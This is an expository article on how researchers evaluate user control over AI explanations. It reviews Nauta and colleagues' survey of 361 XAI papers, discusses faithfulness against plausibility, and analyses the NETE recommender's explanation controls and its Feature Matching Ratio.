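# Evaluating user control over AI explanations: demonstrations and quantitative measures

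## What it means for a user to control an explanation

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain aspects of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour to the people who build it, use it or live with its decisions. Most XAI methods produce one finished explanation. Some let the user change it by asking about another topic, shortening the text, rejecting a reason or moving a slider. *ReasonX* (2026) presents a tool whose users refine an explanation by adding and retracting constraints, and notes that few XAI methods are interactive at all. Researchers who build interactive methods usually say that these methods give users control. They tend to support the claim with a few examples that look right, and only occasionally report how often the control works.

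### A model, a method and an explanation

A website that recommends hotels might run on a predictive model, a program that has learned from past reviews to estimate how much a given traveller would like a given hotel. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explainable AI (XAI), writes the model as f, its input as x and its prediction as f(x). Here x is a traveller paired with a hotel, and f(x) is the predicted rating. An explanation method, e, takes the prediction and produces an explanation of it, e(f(x)), which might be a list of features with scores, a highlighted photograph or a sentence. A method can also explain the whole model, e(f), for instance by summarising what generally raises its predicted ratings. In a few systems, such as a decision tree small enough to read, the model is also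 the explanation method.

Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025), in *FIRE*, built a system that predicts a traveller's opinion of a hotel and explains the prediction. A language model reads old reviews and extracts what travellers want and what hotels offer. A classifier uses those features to predict whether the traveller's opinion will be positive, neutral or negative. A technique called SHAP then calculates how much each feature contributed to the prediction, and a language model writes an explanation from the most influential ones. Their example of the intended output tells the traveller that she will enjoy the hotel because it has a "well-equipped gym" and exercise is important to her.

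Nauta and colleagues define an explanation as a presentation of a machine-learning model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour, so a true sentence about the gym is an explanation only if the gym influenced the prediction.

### Four things called control

Nauta and colleagues define controllability as the extent to which a user can control, correct or interact with an explanation. Their key question for it is "Can the user influence the explanation?" Controllability is one of their Co-12 properties, twelve aspects of explanation quality that researchers can assess separately. The definition covers conversational systems, interactive displays, methods that learn from human feedback and methods that let people make corrections. However, Nauta and colleagues do not accept a method's tuning parameter, such as a penalty on long explanations, as an evaluation of controllability.

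Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, set a stricter requirement, that the user must be able to change the explanation's content. They object that in tools where a user can explore plots or switch between several kinds of explanation, "the system is interactive but the explanation is not". Even with that restriction, people use "control" to mean at least four different things.

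One form of control is choosing what the explanation is about. Our traveller might ask the site to explain why it recommends this hotel without mentioning the gym. Sokol and Flach built a voice-operated system, Glass-Box, that answers requests of this kind about loan decisions with counterfactuals, statements of the form "had this feature been different, the decision would have been different". A user who asks "Why despite?" and names a feature gets a counterfactual that leaves the feature out, while "Why given?" gets one that includes it. The program turns each question into a constraint on the features that the answer may or must use, then searches a decision tree for answers that fit. A user can also narrow the range of cases the explanation covers. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) gives the example of a user who asks for more detail but cares only about "women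 over age 50".

A user can also choose the form of an explanation, such as a chart instead of a paragraph or plain words instead of technical ones. Sokol and Flach give the example of a disease, which a doctor would explain very differently to a medical student than to a patient. Changing the form can also change the content, since cutting an explanation with five reasons down to one line probably removes four of them.

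Correcting the content is more troublesome. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of surveys, separates users who inspect explanations from users who correct them, and cites LearnWithME, a medical decision-support system whose users correct its verbal explanations by imposing constraints. If the traveller reads the gym sentence and replies that she never exercises, the explanation method may have misreported the model, which gave the gym no weight. Or the sentence may be accurate, and the model weighed the gym because its information about her was wrong. In that case, deleting the gym from the sentence without changing the model hides the mistake from the one person who noticed it.

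Finally, a user can change the model itself through the explanation. Sokol and Flach describe an email sorter by Kulesza and colleagues that shows which words counted for and against each category. Users adjust the weights of those words, and the sorter files later messages accordingly. A recent example is Steerling, the language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Its internal concepts help explain its output, and an operator can also modify them while the model runs to change what it does. The paper calls this controllability, but it is control over the model's behaviour rather than over the explanation. *Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (2026) also concerns behaviour, since it examines how well users can steer a recommender's suggestions. A traveller could fully control which hotels a recommender suggests without having any control over the reasons shown beside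 them.

Adding a term u for the user's request to Nauta and colleagues' notation distinguishes these cases. Choosing a topic, choosing a form and correcting a sentence all replace e(f(x)) with something like e(f(x), u) and leave f unchanged. Adjusting the email sorter replaces f with a new model. A researcher has to check the sorter's later predictions to confirm this, because a revised explanation does not establish that the model has changed.

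### An earlier list of requirements

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) proposes that every explanation method come with a standard document covering its functions, operation, usability, safety and validation. The usability section includes "interactiveness", which describes what a controllable process should offer. A user should be able to adjust the level of detail and reverse a step, for example after entering a wrong answer. The system should respect the user's preferences and feedback, and communication should run in both directions. With counterfactual explanations, the user should also be able to request one that contains the information she is interested in, "if one exists".

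In a separate entry, the designer should state whether the explainer can take in feedback, in what form, and how, if at all, that feedback affects the underlying model. This would clear up much of the confusion between correcting an explanation and correcting a model. Our traveller would know whether her remark about exercise had changed next week's recommendations or only the wording of today's explanation.

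The list covers what to provide in much more detail than how to check it. Sokol and Flach suggest a calculation for soundness, their term for how truthful an explanation is to the model, such as a rank correlation between the outputs of the model and the explainer. They suggest no calculation for interactiveness. Some of the requirements would be easy to test. For example, an evaluator could make a change, undo it, and see whether the first explanation comes back.

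The words "if one exists" are needed because sometimes no true explanation fits the request. Glass-Box reports when it has run out of counterfactuals that meet the user's conditions. It can do this because its explanations come from the same decision tree as its decisions. A program that writes fluent sentences about any topic can keep producing explanations after the true ones run out.

### Obeyed, and untrue

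Suppose the recommender predicted a high rating because the hotel is cheap and near the station, and the pool did not affect the prediction. The traveller picks "pool" from a menu of topics and reads that the pool is nice. The system has done what she asked, and the pool may well be nice, but the sentence is false as an explanation of why the site recommended the hotel.

Published systems produce similar text. Sani and colleagues collected outputs from several hotel explainers that learn to write explanations by imitating reviews. One traveller's review had praised the boat trip into town, but all six explanations generated for that case mentioned the pool. They argue that training on reviews confuses a guest's opinion with the system's reasoning.

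Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. The corresponding Co-12 properties are correctness and coherence. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that when a separate component learns to write explanations from human-written examples, plausibility is the dominant property and faithfulness is not guaranteed. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Nauta and colleagues cite a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow looks absurd but correctly shows that the model is bad.

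Jacovi and Goldberg think users cannot tell by careful reading whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, because someone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also don't accept better user performance as proof. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model reasons.

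This makes some good scores hard to interpret. Sani and colleagues calculate how often a generated explanation names the same user need, and the same hotel feature, as the traveller's review. On TripAdvisor data, the rival systems matched the need in 30 to 46 per cent of cases and the feature in 14 to 22 per cent, while FIRE reached 56 and 24 per cent. They treat this as evidence of faithfulness, but a review records what the guest thought, and the model may have relied on something else. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against human-provided reference answers for this reason, and the score looks closer to a measure of plausibility. A better argument for FIRE's faithfulness is that it builds each sentence from the features that SHAP found influential. Even so, a language model writes the final text, and someone would have to check that it kept to those features.

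An explanation can agree with the evidence and the user's interests but misdescribe the model. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (2025) tests whether the text from six recommenders agrees with the available evidence. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) adds that an explanation can be right about the item and still contradict the user's interests, as the gym sentence does for someone who hates exercise. Checking whether an explanation describes the model correctly is even harder when a language model explains its own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the existing tests of faithfulness do not suit such self-explanations.

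Every explanation simplifies, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere and ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes or no. People do seem to care how faithful an explanation is. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 XAI experts and 32 crowd workers with investment experience to rate twelve criteria from 1 to 5 across several imagined uses. Both groups rated faithfulness highest, at 4.30 and 4.38. Interactivity scored about 3.9 with each group, and agreement with what the reader already knows scored lower. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, these respondents most valued a quality they could not have verified by looking at an explanation.

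### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers therefore have to decide who or what will judge. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort the options into three levels, from most to least expensive.

In application-grounded evaluation, a system's intended users, typically domain experts, perform the real task with its explanations. For example, doctors make diagnoses using the explanations, and the researcher records whether they catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how well human-written explanations help with the same task. For the hotel site, the nearest equivalent would be travel agents using the controls while advising actual clients.

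Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation, or work out what would have to change for the output to change. Simpler tasks cost less to run and allow larger samples, but Liao and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such tasks were poor predictors of success on real ones. What the researcher asks also matters, because a participant's report of feeling in control does not show that the controls work.

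Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. A program calculates a formal proxy for explanation quality. On the hotel site, it could submit ten thousand topic requests and count how many of the resulting sentences mention the requested topic. This kind of evaluation suits methods that are too immature for user studies, or situations where experiments on people would be unethical. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it fits best once human experiments have validated the kind of model or measure being used. The hard part is choosing the proxy, since even the sentence about the pool would receive full marks on the topic count.

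Worked examples and interface demonstrations don't belong to any of the three levels. Doshi-Velez and Kim say much of the field's evaluation relies on the attitude that "you'll know it when you see it". They grant that this has some value, because an explanation that seems reasonable to people has passed a first test. But the researcher usually picks the example, and one success doesn't show how often failures occur. Nauta and colleagues found that a third of the papers introducing an XAI method offered only this kind of evidence.

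## How 361 papers evaluated explanations, and the two that measured control

Nauta and colleagues reached that figure by reading the papers. In May 2021 they searched DBLP, a computer-science bibliography, for papers from the 2014 to 2020 meetings of twelve leading AI conferences, which covered machine learning, computer vision, language processing, data mining and web search. They found 606 papers whose titles contained a word beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". Removing workshop papers, tutorials, demonstrations and other companion pieces left 494. They then kept only original work that introduced, applied or evaluated a way of explaining a machine-learning model, which left 361 papers. Of these, 312 introduced a new method.

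The reviewers read the main text of each paper and recorded whether it offered anything beyond examples and, if so, which of the Co-12 properties it evaluated. Two people checked whether 81 of the candidate papers belonged in the sample, and agreed on 68. The first reader had doubts about most of the 81, so agreement on the other candidates would probably have been higher.

The team counted only evaluations of explanations and left out measurements of the model itself, such as its accuracy, so their count excludes some measurements of control. For example, if a researcher let users correct a model through its explanations and then showed that the model made fewer mistakes, she would have measured a kind of control, but the team would not have counted her result.

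### What the papers offered as evidence

Of the 312 papers that introduced a method, 33 per cent offered only what Nauta and colleagues call anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing. Some quantitative evaluation appeared in 58 per cent and a user study in 22 per cent, with some papers containing both. Only 23 per cent of the user studies involved domain experts, or about one in twenty of the 312 papers.

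The share of papers that offered only examples fell over the period, the share with quantitative evaluations rose slightly, and the share with user studies stayed at around a fifth. Nunes and Jannach had earlier found much less evaluation. Only 21 per cent of the 190 studies they reviewed, dating from 1990 to 2017, contained any evaluation beyond toy examples. Nauta and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the field is maturing, though they admit that their choice of conferences may have contributed.

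Seventy-three papers counted as quantitative although they measured only one property, often coherence (the Co-12 name for plausibility). The measurements in papers that covered only coherence did not show whether the explanations described the model.

### Two papers out of 361

Authors who gave users some control usually argued that it improved the explanations, or showed an example of it in use. Nauta and colleagues found only two papers that quantified it. Chen and colleagues describe a recommender that revises its explanations in conversation with the user, and Dong and colleagues describe a network that learns from human corrections to give better explanations.

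The share of papers that measured control should be calculated only among those that gave users some control. The review doesn't count these papers, but it cites six as examples of methods to which controllability applies, including the two that measured it. The right denominator is therefore at least six and probably far below 361, so it is misleading to say that about half of one per cent of papers (two out of 361) measured control.

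Nearly seventy of the papers that introduced a method reported a user study. Nauta and colleagues list the main measures that researchers used with human participants, such as asking people to rate explanations, choose between them or predict the model's output. They link none of these measures to controllability, and the list includes no measure of whether participants could get the explanation they wanted.

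### Quality before and after feedback

Nauta and colleagues call the measure they found in both papers Human Feedback Impact, which is the improvement in explanation quality after people have given feedback. As a formula:

Human Feedback Impact = Q(after) − Q(before)

Q is any score the researcher chooses for explanation quality. Suppose the hotel site explains 100 recommendations, and 40 of the explanations name a feature that the traveller later praises in a review. The site revises its explanations after travellers give feedback, and 55 now name such a feature. Human Feedback Impact is 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

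The 15-point gain doesn't show whether the site did what any particular traveller asked. Fifteen explanations may have improved while the rest stayed the same, or 40 may have improved while 25 got worse. In the second case, a quarter of the travellers gave feedback and lost a good explanation.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the feedback. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly warn that when explanations are used to improve a model, a change in scores after the update does not show that the explanations helped. They recommend comparing people who had explanations with people who did not. Human Feedback Impact needs a similar comparison. If the site could have reached 50 matches by training for longer without feedback, feedback accounts for only five of the 15 points.

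The choice of Q matters most. Nauta and colleagues link Human Feedback Impact to both controllability and coherence, probably because both papers scored their explanations against reference texts, using measures of word overlap such as BLEU and ROUGE. A higher score means that the explanations have become more like the ones people wrote, which is an increase in plausibility.

Faithfulness can fall at the same time. Suppose 70 of the site's original 100 explanations named a feature that influenced the prediction, but only 60 of the revised ones did. Human Feedback Impact would be +15 points when explanations are scored against the travellers' reviews, and −10 points when they are scored against the model's behaviour. The definition allows either score as Q, so a reported improvement means little unless the reader knows which one was used.

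Nauta and colleagues classify this as an automated measure, not a user study, even though people take part. They regard the user as a component of the system because these methods need human input to produce their best explanations. Users supply feedback, but researchers don't ask them whether they got what they wanted. Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring this by also calculating the share of a user's stated interests and dislikes that the explanation respects. Nauta and colleagues point out that researchers could calculate this share from an existing dataset of user interests, without live users.

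### Why a tuning parameter did not count

Nauta and colleagues don't explain why they don't count tuning parameters, such as a penalty on long explanations, as evidence of control, but the decision makes sense. A parameter is part of the method, and its existence doesn't show that adjusting it changes the explanations.

Studies that vary the parameter and record the result are harder to classify. A plot of explanation length against the penalty measures the effect of a setting, and if the user can change that setting with a slider, the plot also measures something about the user's control. Under the Co-12 scheme, however, it would probably count as an evaluation of compactness, the property that covers an explanation's size. The sample may therefore contain measurements of control that were classified as evaluations of other properties.

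*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, a 2026 proposal for documenting such measures, suggests that this kind of ambiguity is common. It draws on eleven surveys and identifies five recurring problems, one of which is that researchers introduce metrics without saying which property the metrics are meant to measure. A reviewer then has to decide, and two reviewers could reasonably put the same plot in different categories.

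### How far the finding reaches

Nauta and colleagues know that they missed relevant papers, but believe their sample is representative enough to support conclusions about the whole XAI literature. This seems too optimistic for user control. The twelve conferences do not include CHI, the best-known conference on human-computer interaction, or IUI, which covers intelligent user interfaces. People who design user controls are especially likely to publish at these two conferences.

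Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that user studies are more common at human-computer interaction venues. They also cite Smith-Renner and colleagues' study of explanations and feedback in interactive machine learning, presented at CHI in 2020. Its title contains both "explainability" and "explanations", so it would have matched the review's search if CHI had been on the list of venues.

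In the review, roughly half the papers at the more application-oriented conferences offered only anecdotal evidence, compared with 20 to 30 per cent at the more theoretical ones. Since the share varies this much among twelve AI conferences, it could easily be different at a conference about interfaces.

The missing literature may not contain many controllable explanations, though. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 articles with user studies, from databases that cover human-computer interaction and information science. Citing earlier reviews, they report that most explanations are still static. They also describe growing interest in interactive designs, and one of the reviews they cite lists nine things a user might do with an explanation, including filtering it, comparing cases and asking questions.

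Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that, by searching only titles, they also missed papers about "intelligibility" or "transparency" and papers named after a specific technique. They would also have missed a paper whose title promised a "controllable" or "interactive" system but included none of the three search terms. They had limited time, so they chose a search with few irrelevant results over one that found everything. They did not read appendices either, so they would not have counted a measurement reported only there.

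All these gaps could have left out papers that measured control, so two is a minimum count. Excluding demonstration papers probably had a different effect. An interface demonstration is a natural way to present a controllable explanation, so including these papers might have added many more systems that were shown to offer control but not measured for it.

The data also end in 2020, before chatbots made it normal to ask a computer for a shorter or simpler answer. The finding is good evidence that researchers at the main AI conferences rarely measured control in the years covered, but it is weak evidence about interface research and no evidence about current practice.

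### What later reviewers counted

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 XAI papers from Scopus, a database of academic literature, for phrases that suggested human involvement. This left 253 papers, of which 128 had tested their explanations with people. That is 0.7 per cent of the total, while Nauta's team found 22 per cent by reading papers.

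Most of the gap probably comes from the search. Suh and colleagues' search would match "user evaluation", "user feedback" and "user interview", but "study" was not among the terms, so it would miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". They correctly argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure to only 7 per cent, but the comparison with Nauta's sample suggests that the error could be larger. Their results are more useful for the 237 relevant papers that did contain such phrases. In 46 per cent of these, nobody had tested the explanations with people.

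Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each of 617 XAI papers from recent meetings of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. On average, 56 per cent of the papers claimed to test faithfulness and 11 per cent claimed a user study. Nauta's sample, where 22 per cent had a user study, covered more conferences, so the difference does not show that user studies have become rarer. When the team asked the same questions about papers from CVPR and ACL, two of those other conferences, between 19 and 20 per cent at each claimed a user study.

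They also asked whether each paper claimed to study interactive explanations, and the answer was yes for 18 per cent, or a little over a hundred papers. The earlier review lacked this figure, but it is only a rough estimate. The researchers checked just 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, and errors at that rate could make the figure much too high or too low. They did not include a question about whether anyone had measured the user's control among their twenty, so we still don't know how many of these hundred or so papers did.

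In the seminar report by Stumpf and colleagues, the philosopher Timo Speith describes preliminary results from a review of 160 publications, which together propose nearly 250 properties for evaluating XAI. Many of the names are synonyms or overlap in meaning, so two researchers can easily measure the same thing without noticing.

People tend to drop controllability when they consolidate these lists. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that had introduced evaluation metrics, sorted the metrics into 41 groups and proposed seven desirable properties. They left out controllability because they consider it a matter of presentation and not necessarily of the explanation itself, and because they wanted metrics that require no users, whereas Nauta's only measurement of control required them.

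Neither reason is convincing. A traveller who asks for an explanation without the gym changes its content as well as its presentation. Nauta's team had also described a measure that doesn't need live users, which checks explanations against interests already recorded in a dataset. Dembinsky and colleagues could have included it under their own rules.

*XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, by Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, includes controllability only as part of actionability, which concerns whether an explanation suggests ways to change the model or its output. Other researchers had expanded the Co-12 properties to 17 for legal purposes, and Krutský's team reduced them to six. The researchers argue that a controllable explanation gives the user more precise actions to take. But a single score for both properties would hide the difference between them, because a loan applicant may learn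 how to get a different decision without having any say over the explanation, or be able to rephrase the explanation at will without learning how to get the loan.

The seminar participants list "modifiability" among the criteria that an earlier taxonomy by Liao and colleagues lacked or defined poorly. They then define understanding, fidelity, stability, trust, reliance and team performance, but not modifiability. User-centred research has similar priorities. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) notes that most papers measure understanding, trust and performance.

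### Why researchers rely on examples

Some authors explain why they did not evaluate their explanations. Nauta and colleagues found some who saw no need for a test because they considered their model interpretable by design, and others who offered a mathematical argument instead of an experiment. Suh and colleagues also found claims that a method was explainable by design. In their reading, other papers stated or implied that an explanation was obviously clear because it was short or in ordinary language. Some authors thought it was enough to have trained their system on data from people.

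These are poor reasons to skip evaluating control. A readable decision tree can still have a broken menu, and a fluent sentence can fail to do what the user requested. Even the general argument from design has limits, since a model that is transparent in principle can be too large for anyone to follow.

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who use XAI methods about a recent project, and 15 said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed they were because they matched expectations. Most respondents worked in academia, so the same difficulty may well affect people who write papers. However, Moshkovitz and colleagues did not ask why anyone published examples instead of measurements.

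Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest "anecdotally" that machine-learning researchers may avoid user studies because these studies are slow and expensive. This is plausible, but it cannot explain the lack of automated measurements, which take little money and no participants.

A more likely obstacle is that researchers have no standard measure of control to copy. At least until 2020, someone introducing a new control had only two papers to imitate, whereas dozens of published tests measure the faithfulness of heatmaps. Success may also be hard to define, because a dataset may contain a reference explanation for each prediction but rarely has one for each change a user might request.

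Incentives could matter too. In the sample of 617 papers, 77 per cent presented a new method as their main contribution, and Moshkovitz and colleagues want peer reviewers to give more credit for the design of evaluations. If reviewers accept a working example as enough evidence of control, authors have little reason to provide more. This is a guess, because nobody in these reviews asked the people who built controllable explanations why they had stopped at an example.

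## A review-sentence generator: first demonstrated, then measured

Nauta and colleagues' count of two was a minimum. It omitted a measurement of NETE, a program that writes one-sentence explanations for recommended hotels, restaurants and films. Its developers published two papers about it in 2020. In April, *Towards Controllable Explanation Generation for Recommender Systems via Neural Template* (Li, Chen and Zhang, 2020) presented a web demonstration and a few examples as proof that users could control the explanations. In October, *Generate Neural Template Explanations for Recommendation* (Li, Zhang and Chen, 2020) reported how often one of the controls worked. That figure supports part of the earlier claim but does not account for the failures seen in the examples.

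### How NETE writes a sentence

Earlier generators tended to write sentences that were either repetitive or uninformative. Some filled a gap in a fixed sentence, such as "You may be interested in [feature], on which this product performs well", so they praised a bathtub and a noodle soup in the same words. Others learned to write freely by imitating reviews, and produced lines like "I'm not sure if I need to go back", which gives a customer no information about the restaurant. NETE (Neural Template) learns its sentence patterns from reviews but builds each sentence around a chosen feature.

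One part of NETE predicts the rating, from 1 to 5, that a user would give an item. Its only inputs are the user's and item's ID numbers, and it represents each ID as a list of numerical values learned from past ratings. The other part writes the explanation from four inputs: the user, the item, a feature such as "rooms", and a sentiment, which is negative if the predicted rating is below 3 and positive otherwise.

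To write, the program combines the user, the item and the sentiment into a starting state and then adds one word at a time. Two small neural networks contribute to each word. The context network receives the word that the program has just written, while the feature network receives the chosen feature again at every step. A gate mixes their outputs:

h = (1 − k) × h(context) + k × h(feature)

The program calculates a new k, between 0 and 1, for each word. The context network dominates when k is low and supplies connecting words such as "the" or "were", while a high k lets the feature network dominate, making "rooms" likely. The program always picks the most probable word and writes at most 15 words per sentence.

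Training makes it likely that "rooms" will appear, but nothing in this procedure guarantees it. From each review, Li and colleagues took one sentence that mentioned a feature and trained NETE to reproduce it given the reviewer, the item, the feature and the sentiment the reviewer expressed about that feature. NETE therefore learns to predict what a particular guest would write about a hotel's rooms.

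Getting a sentence about a chosen topic is different from learning why the predictor gave the hotel a high rating. The predictor does not take features as input, so it has no value for rooms that an explanation could report. The writing part doesn't share the predictor's values for users and items either, because Li and colleagues train the two parts separately. It uses the predicted rating only to check whether it is below 3. In the notation e(f(x), u), f(x) supplies the result of that check, and the user changes u by picking a new topic.

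### The web page and the eight sentences

A visitor to the demonstration page chose a user and a hotel from drop-down menus and pressed a button to see the predicted rating. The visitor could then edit the rating, pick a feature and press a second button to get a sentence such as "the room is spacious and comfortable". If the chosen user had reviewed the hotel, the review appeared underneath. Visitors could only choose users from the dataset, so they never saw an explanation of a recommendation meant for them.

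Editing the rating is an odd form of control. If the model predicts 4.09 and the visitor changes it to 2.00, NETE generates a complaint that justifies a rating the model did not give. This is a reasonable way to test whether the generator responds to its inputs, but the complaint cannot faithfully explain the model's prediction.

Li and colleagues tested controllability in a case study of two TripAdvisor users, generating eight sentences by combining two features with two ratings for each user. The controls worked for the first user. Lowering the rating from the predicted 4.09 to 2.00 changed the description of the rooms from very comfortable to "not very comfortable", and changed advice to ask for higher floors to "It was not a high floor".

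For the second user, lowering the rating from 3.73 to 2.00 failed both times. The sentence about floors still praised a spacious room high in the building, and the one about rooms was "The rooms are very small and the rooms are very spacious." Li and colleagues suggest that this user may never have written anything negative, which would have made the program less sensitive to the setting. They conclude that the case study "proves that our model is controllable", but add that users cannot always control the sentiment.

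All eight sentences stay on the chosen topic. The researchers lowered the rating for four of them. Two of those are negative, one is positive and one is self-contradictory. Four selected sentences are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that the sentiment control can fail even when the topic control works, and that the sentiment control may work for one user but not for another.

### What the ten volunteers judged

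The April paper also reports a study with ten volunteers, mostly postgraduate students from the researchers' department. For 20 restaurant cases, each volunteer saw a sentence from a real review and decided which of two generated sentences was closer to it in meaning. One came from NETE and the other from Att2Seq, an older generator that uses only the user, the item and the rating. On average, eight of the ten volunteers chose NETE's sentence, and seven of the ten said NETE's sentences would help them evaluate a feature of a restaurant.

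The researchers gave only NETE a feature to write about, and they say this may be why it won. If they took that feature from the real review, as they did in their main tests in October, NETE had a hint about the real review that Att2Seq lacked.

Neither question was about control. To test control, volunteers would have had to request a change and judge whether the new sentence reflected it. Li and colleagues evidently recognized this, because they ended with a plan to verify controllability "quantitatively through human evaluation". The October paper did measure controllability quantitatively, but with a program instead of human evaluators.

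### Counting the requested word

The measure is the Feature Matching Ratio (FMR), the share of generated sentences that contain the feature NETE received as input:

FMR = (1/N) × Σ δ(f ∈ Ŝ)

N is the number of sentences, f is the feature supplied for a given user and item, and Ŝ is the sentence NETE generated for them. The function δ equals 1 if the feature appears in the sentence and 0 otherwise. FMR is a compliance rate, meaning the share of requests that the explanations satisfy. The feedback satisfaction ratio is also a compliance rate and measures how often a conversational recommender follows its users' feedback.

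Suppose the hotel site receives five requests:

| Requested feature | Sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| rooms | The rooms are comfortable. | 1 |
| pool | The pool is nice. | 1 |
| gym | The gym is well equipped. | 1 |
| breakfast | The staff were friendly. | 0 |
| location | It is two minutes from the station. | 0 |

The FMR is 3/5, or 0.60. It would still be 0.60 if the hotel had no gym. The last sentence scores 0 even though it answers the request.

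Li and colleagues calculated FMR on three sets of reviews: TripAdvisor reviews by people who had reviewed hotels in Hong Kong, Yelp restaurant reviews, and Amazon reviews of films and television. They set aside a tenth of each set for testing, or tens of thousands of reviews per dataset. For each test review, they gave NETE the user, the item and a feature from a sentence the user had written, which served as the reference. NETE's FMR was 0.78 on TripAdvisor, 0.80 on Yelp and 0.71 on Amazon. They took these scores as a sign of good controllability.

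To interpret these figures, we need to know how often the word would have appeared without a request. A generator that always wrote about rooms would match every request for rooms. Li and colleagues gave no such baseline, but the same three researchers published one a year later. *Personalized Transformer for Explainable Recommendation* (2021) presents a generator called PETER and a second version, PETER+, that is given the feature. PETER's sentences contained the reference feature in 7 per cent of TripAdvisor cases, 8 per cent of Yelp cases and 12 per cent of Amazon cases. For PETER+, the figures were 89, 86 and 77 per cent.

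That comparison is much better evidence of control than the eight sentences. It covers many cases that nobody picked by hand, and it shows that supplying the feature changes what the generator writes about.

### Requests the data would not have produced

A test that takes its requests from real review sentences is an easy one, because NETE has to discuss the rooms for someone who went on to write about them. Our traveller might choose "gym" out of curiosity, or because she is travelling with a friend who exercises, and the program could not have predicted that from her past reviews.

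Li and colleagues also tested a version called NETE-PMI, which predicts a feature instead of taking it from the reference sentence. It picks the feature from the item's reviews that is most strongly associated with the features the user has mentioned before. It measures association with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two features occur together with how often they would by chance. With predicted features, FMR fell to 0.38 on TripAdvisor, 0.58 on Yelp and 0.50 on Amazon.

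The researchers presented this version favourably. They suggested that NETE-PMI's sentences were more varied because the combination of user, item and feature may be uncommon in the training data. They took the results to show that NETE could handle unseen features, and called its FMR competitive with the baselines, although their table contains no FMR for any rival system. It seems more natural to read the results as showing a limitation. If unfamiliar combinations are the cause, the control weakens when a request departs from what the user would have written anyway, which is presumably when she would most want it.

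There is another possible cause. Pointwise mutual information penalises common features, so NETE-PMI may have received rarer words, which any generator would find harder to use. A later experiment makes this less likely to be the whole story. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Explanations for Recommendation with Rating and Feature via Maximizing Mutual Information*, considered it more realistic to estimate the feature than to copy it from a test review. They chose only among the 50 most popular features in each dataset, using how often the user mentioned each one and how often and how favourably reviewers mentioned it for the item. NETE did even worse:

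| Dataset | Feature from the reference sentence (Li and colleagues) | Predicted feature (Li and colleagues) | Estimated popular feature (Zhao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TripAdvisor | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Yelp | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Amazon | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The last column is not strictly comparable with the others because Zhao and colleagues filtered the reviews differently, for example by removing those whose grammatical subject was "I" or "we". But PETER+'s figures also fell, from 89, 86 and 77 per cent in its developers' tests to 56, 46 and 52 per cent in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so the problem does not seem limited to NETE.

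Giving NETE the feature word from the reviewer's own sentence had also raised its other scores. On TripAdvisor, its BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with the reviewer's sentence in runs of up to four words, was 3.66 with that word and 0.82 with a predicted one. Att2Seq, which uses no feature word, scored 1.01. Most of NETE's apparent advantage in writing like the reviewer therefore came from having part of the reviewer's sentence as input.

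Even the harder tests don't cover some ordinary requests. NETE-PMI chooses only features that reviewers have already mentioned for the item, so its score doesn't show what happens when a traveller asks about a hotel's wheelchair access and no review mentions it. NETE cannot respond that the information is unavailable.

### What a matching word leaves out

In one example from the October paper, a guest had rated a hotel 4 out of 5 and described it as "very close to the airport". NETE predicted a rating of 2.76, which set the sentiment to negative. Given the feature "airport", it generated "It is not close to the airport." Li and colleagues offer this as evidence that NETE takes sentiment into account, which it does. The sentence also raises the FMR because it contains the requested word, even though it is false unless the guest was mistaken.

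FMR also ignores sentiment. It would give full marks to both of the second user's failed sentences in the April case study, including the one that describes the rooms as both small and spacious. With strict word matching, FMR would reject one of the successes, "It was not a high floor", because the requested feature was "floors".

FMR does not test faithfulness either. The survey *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022) lists it alongside measures that do so more directly. One removes the features named in an explanation and checks whether the item is still recommended, and another does the same check after keeping only those features. In this form, neither test would work on NETE, because its predictor has no features to remove.

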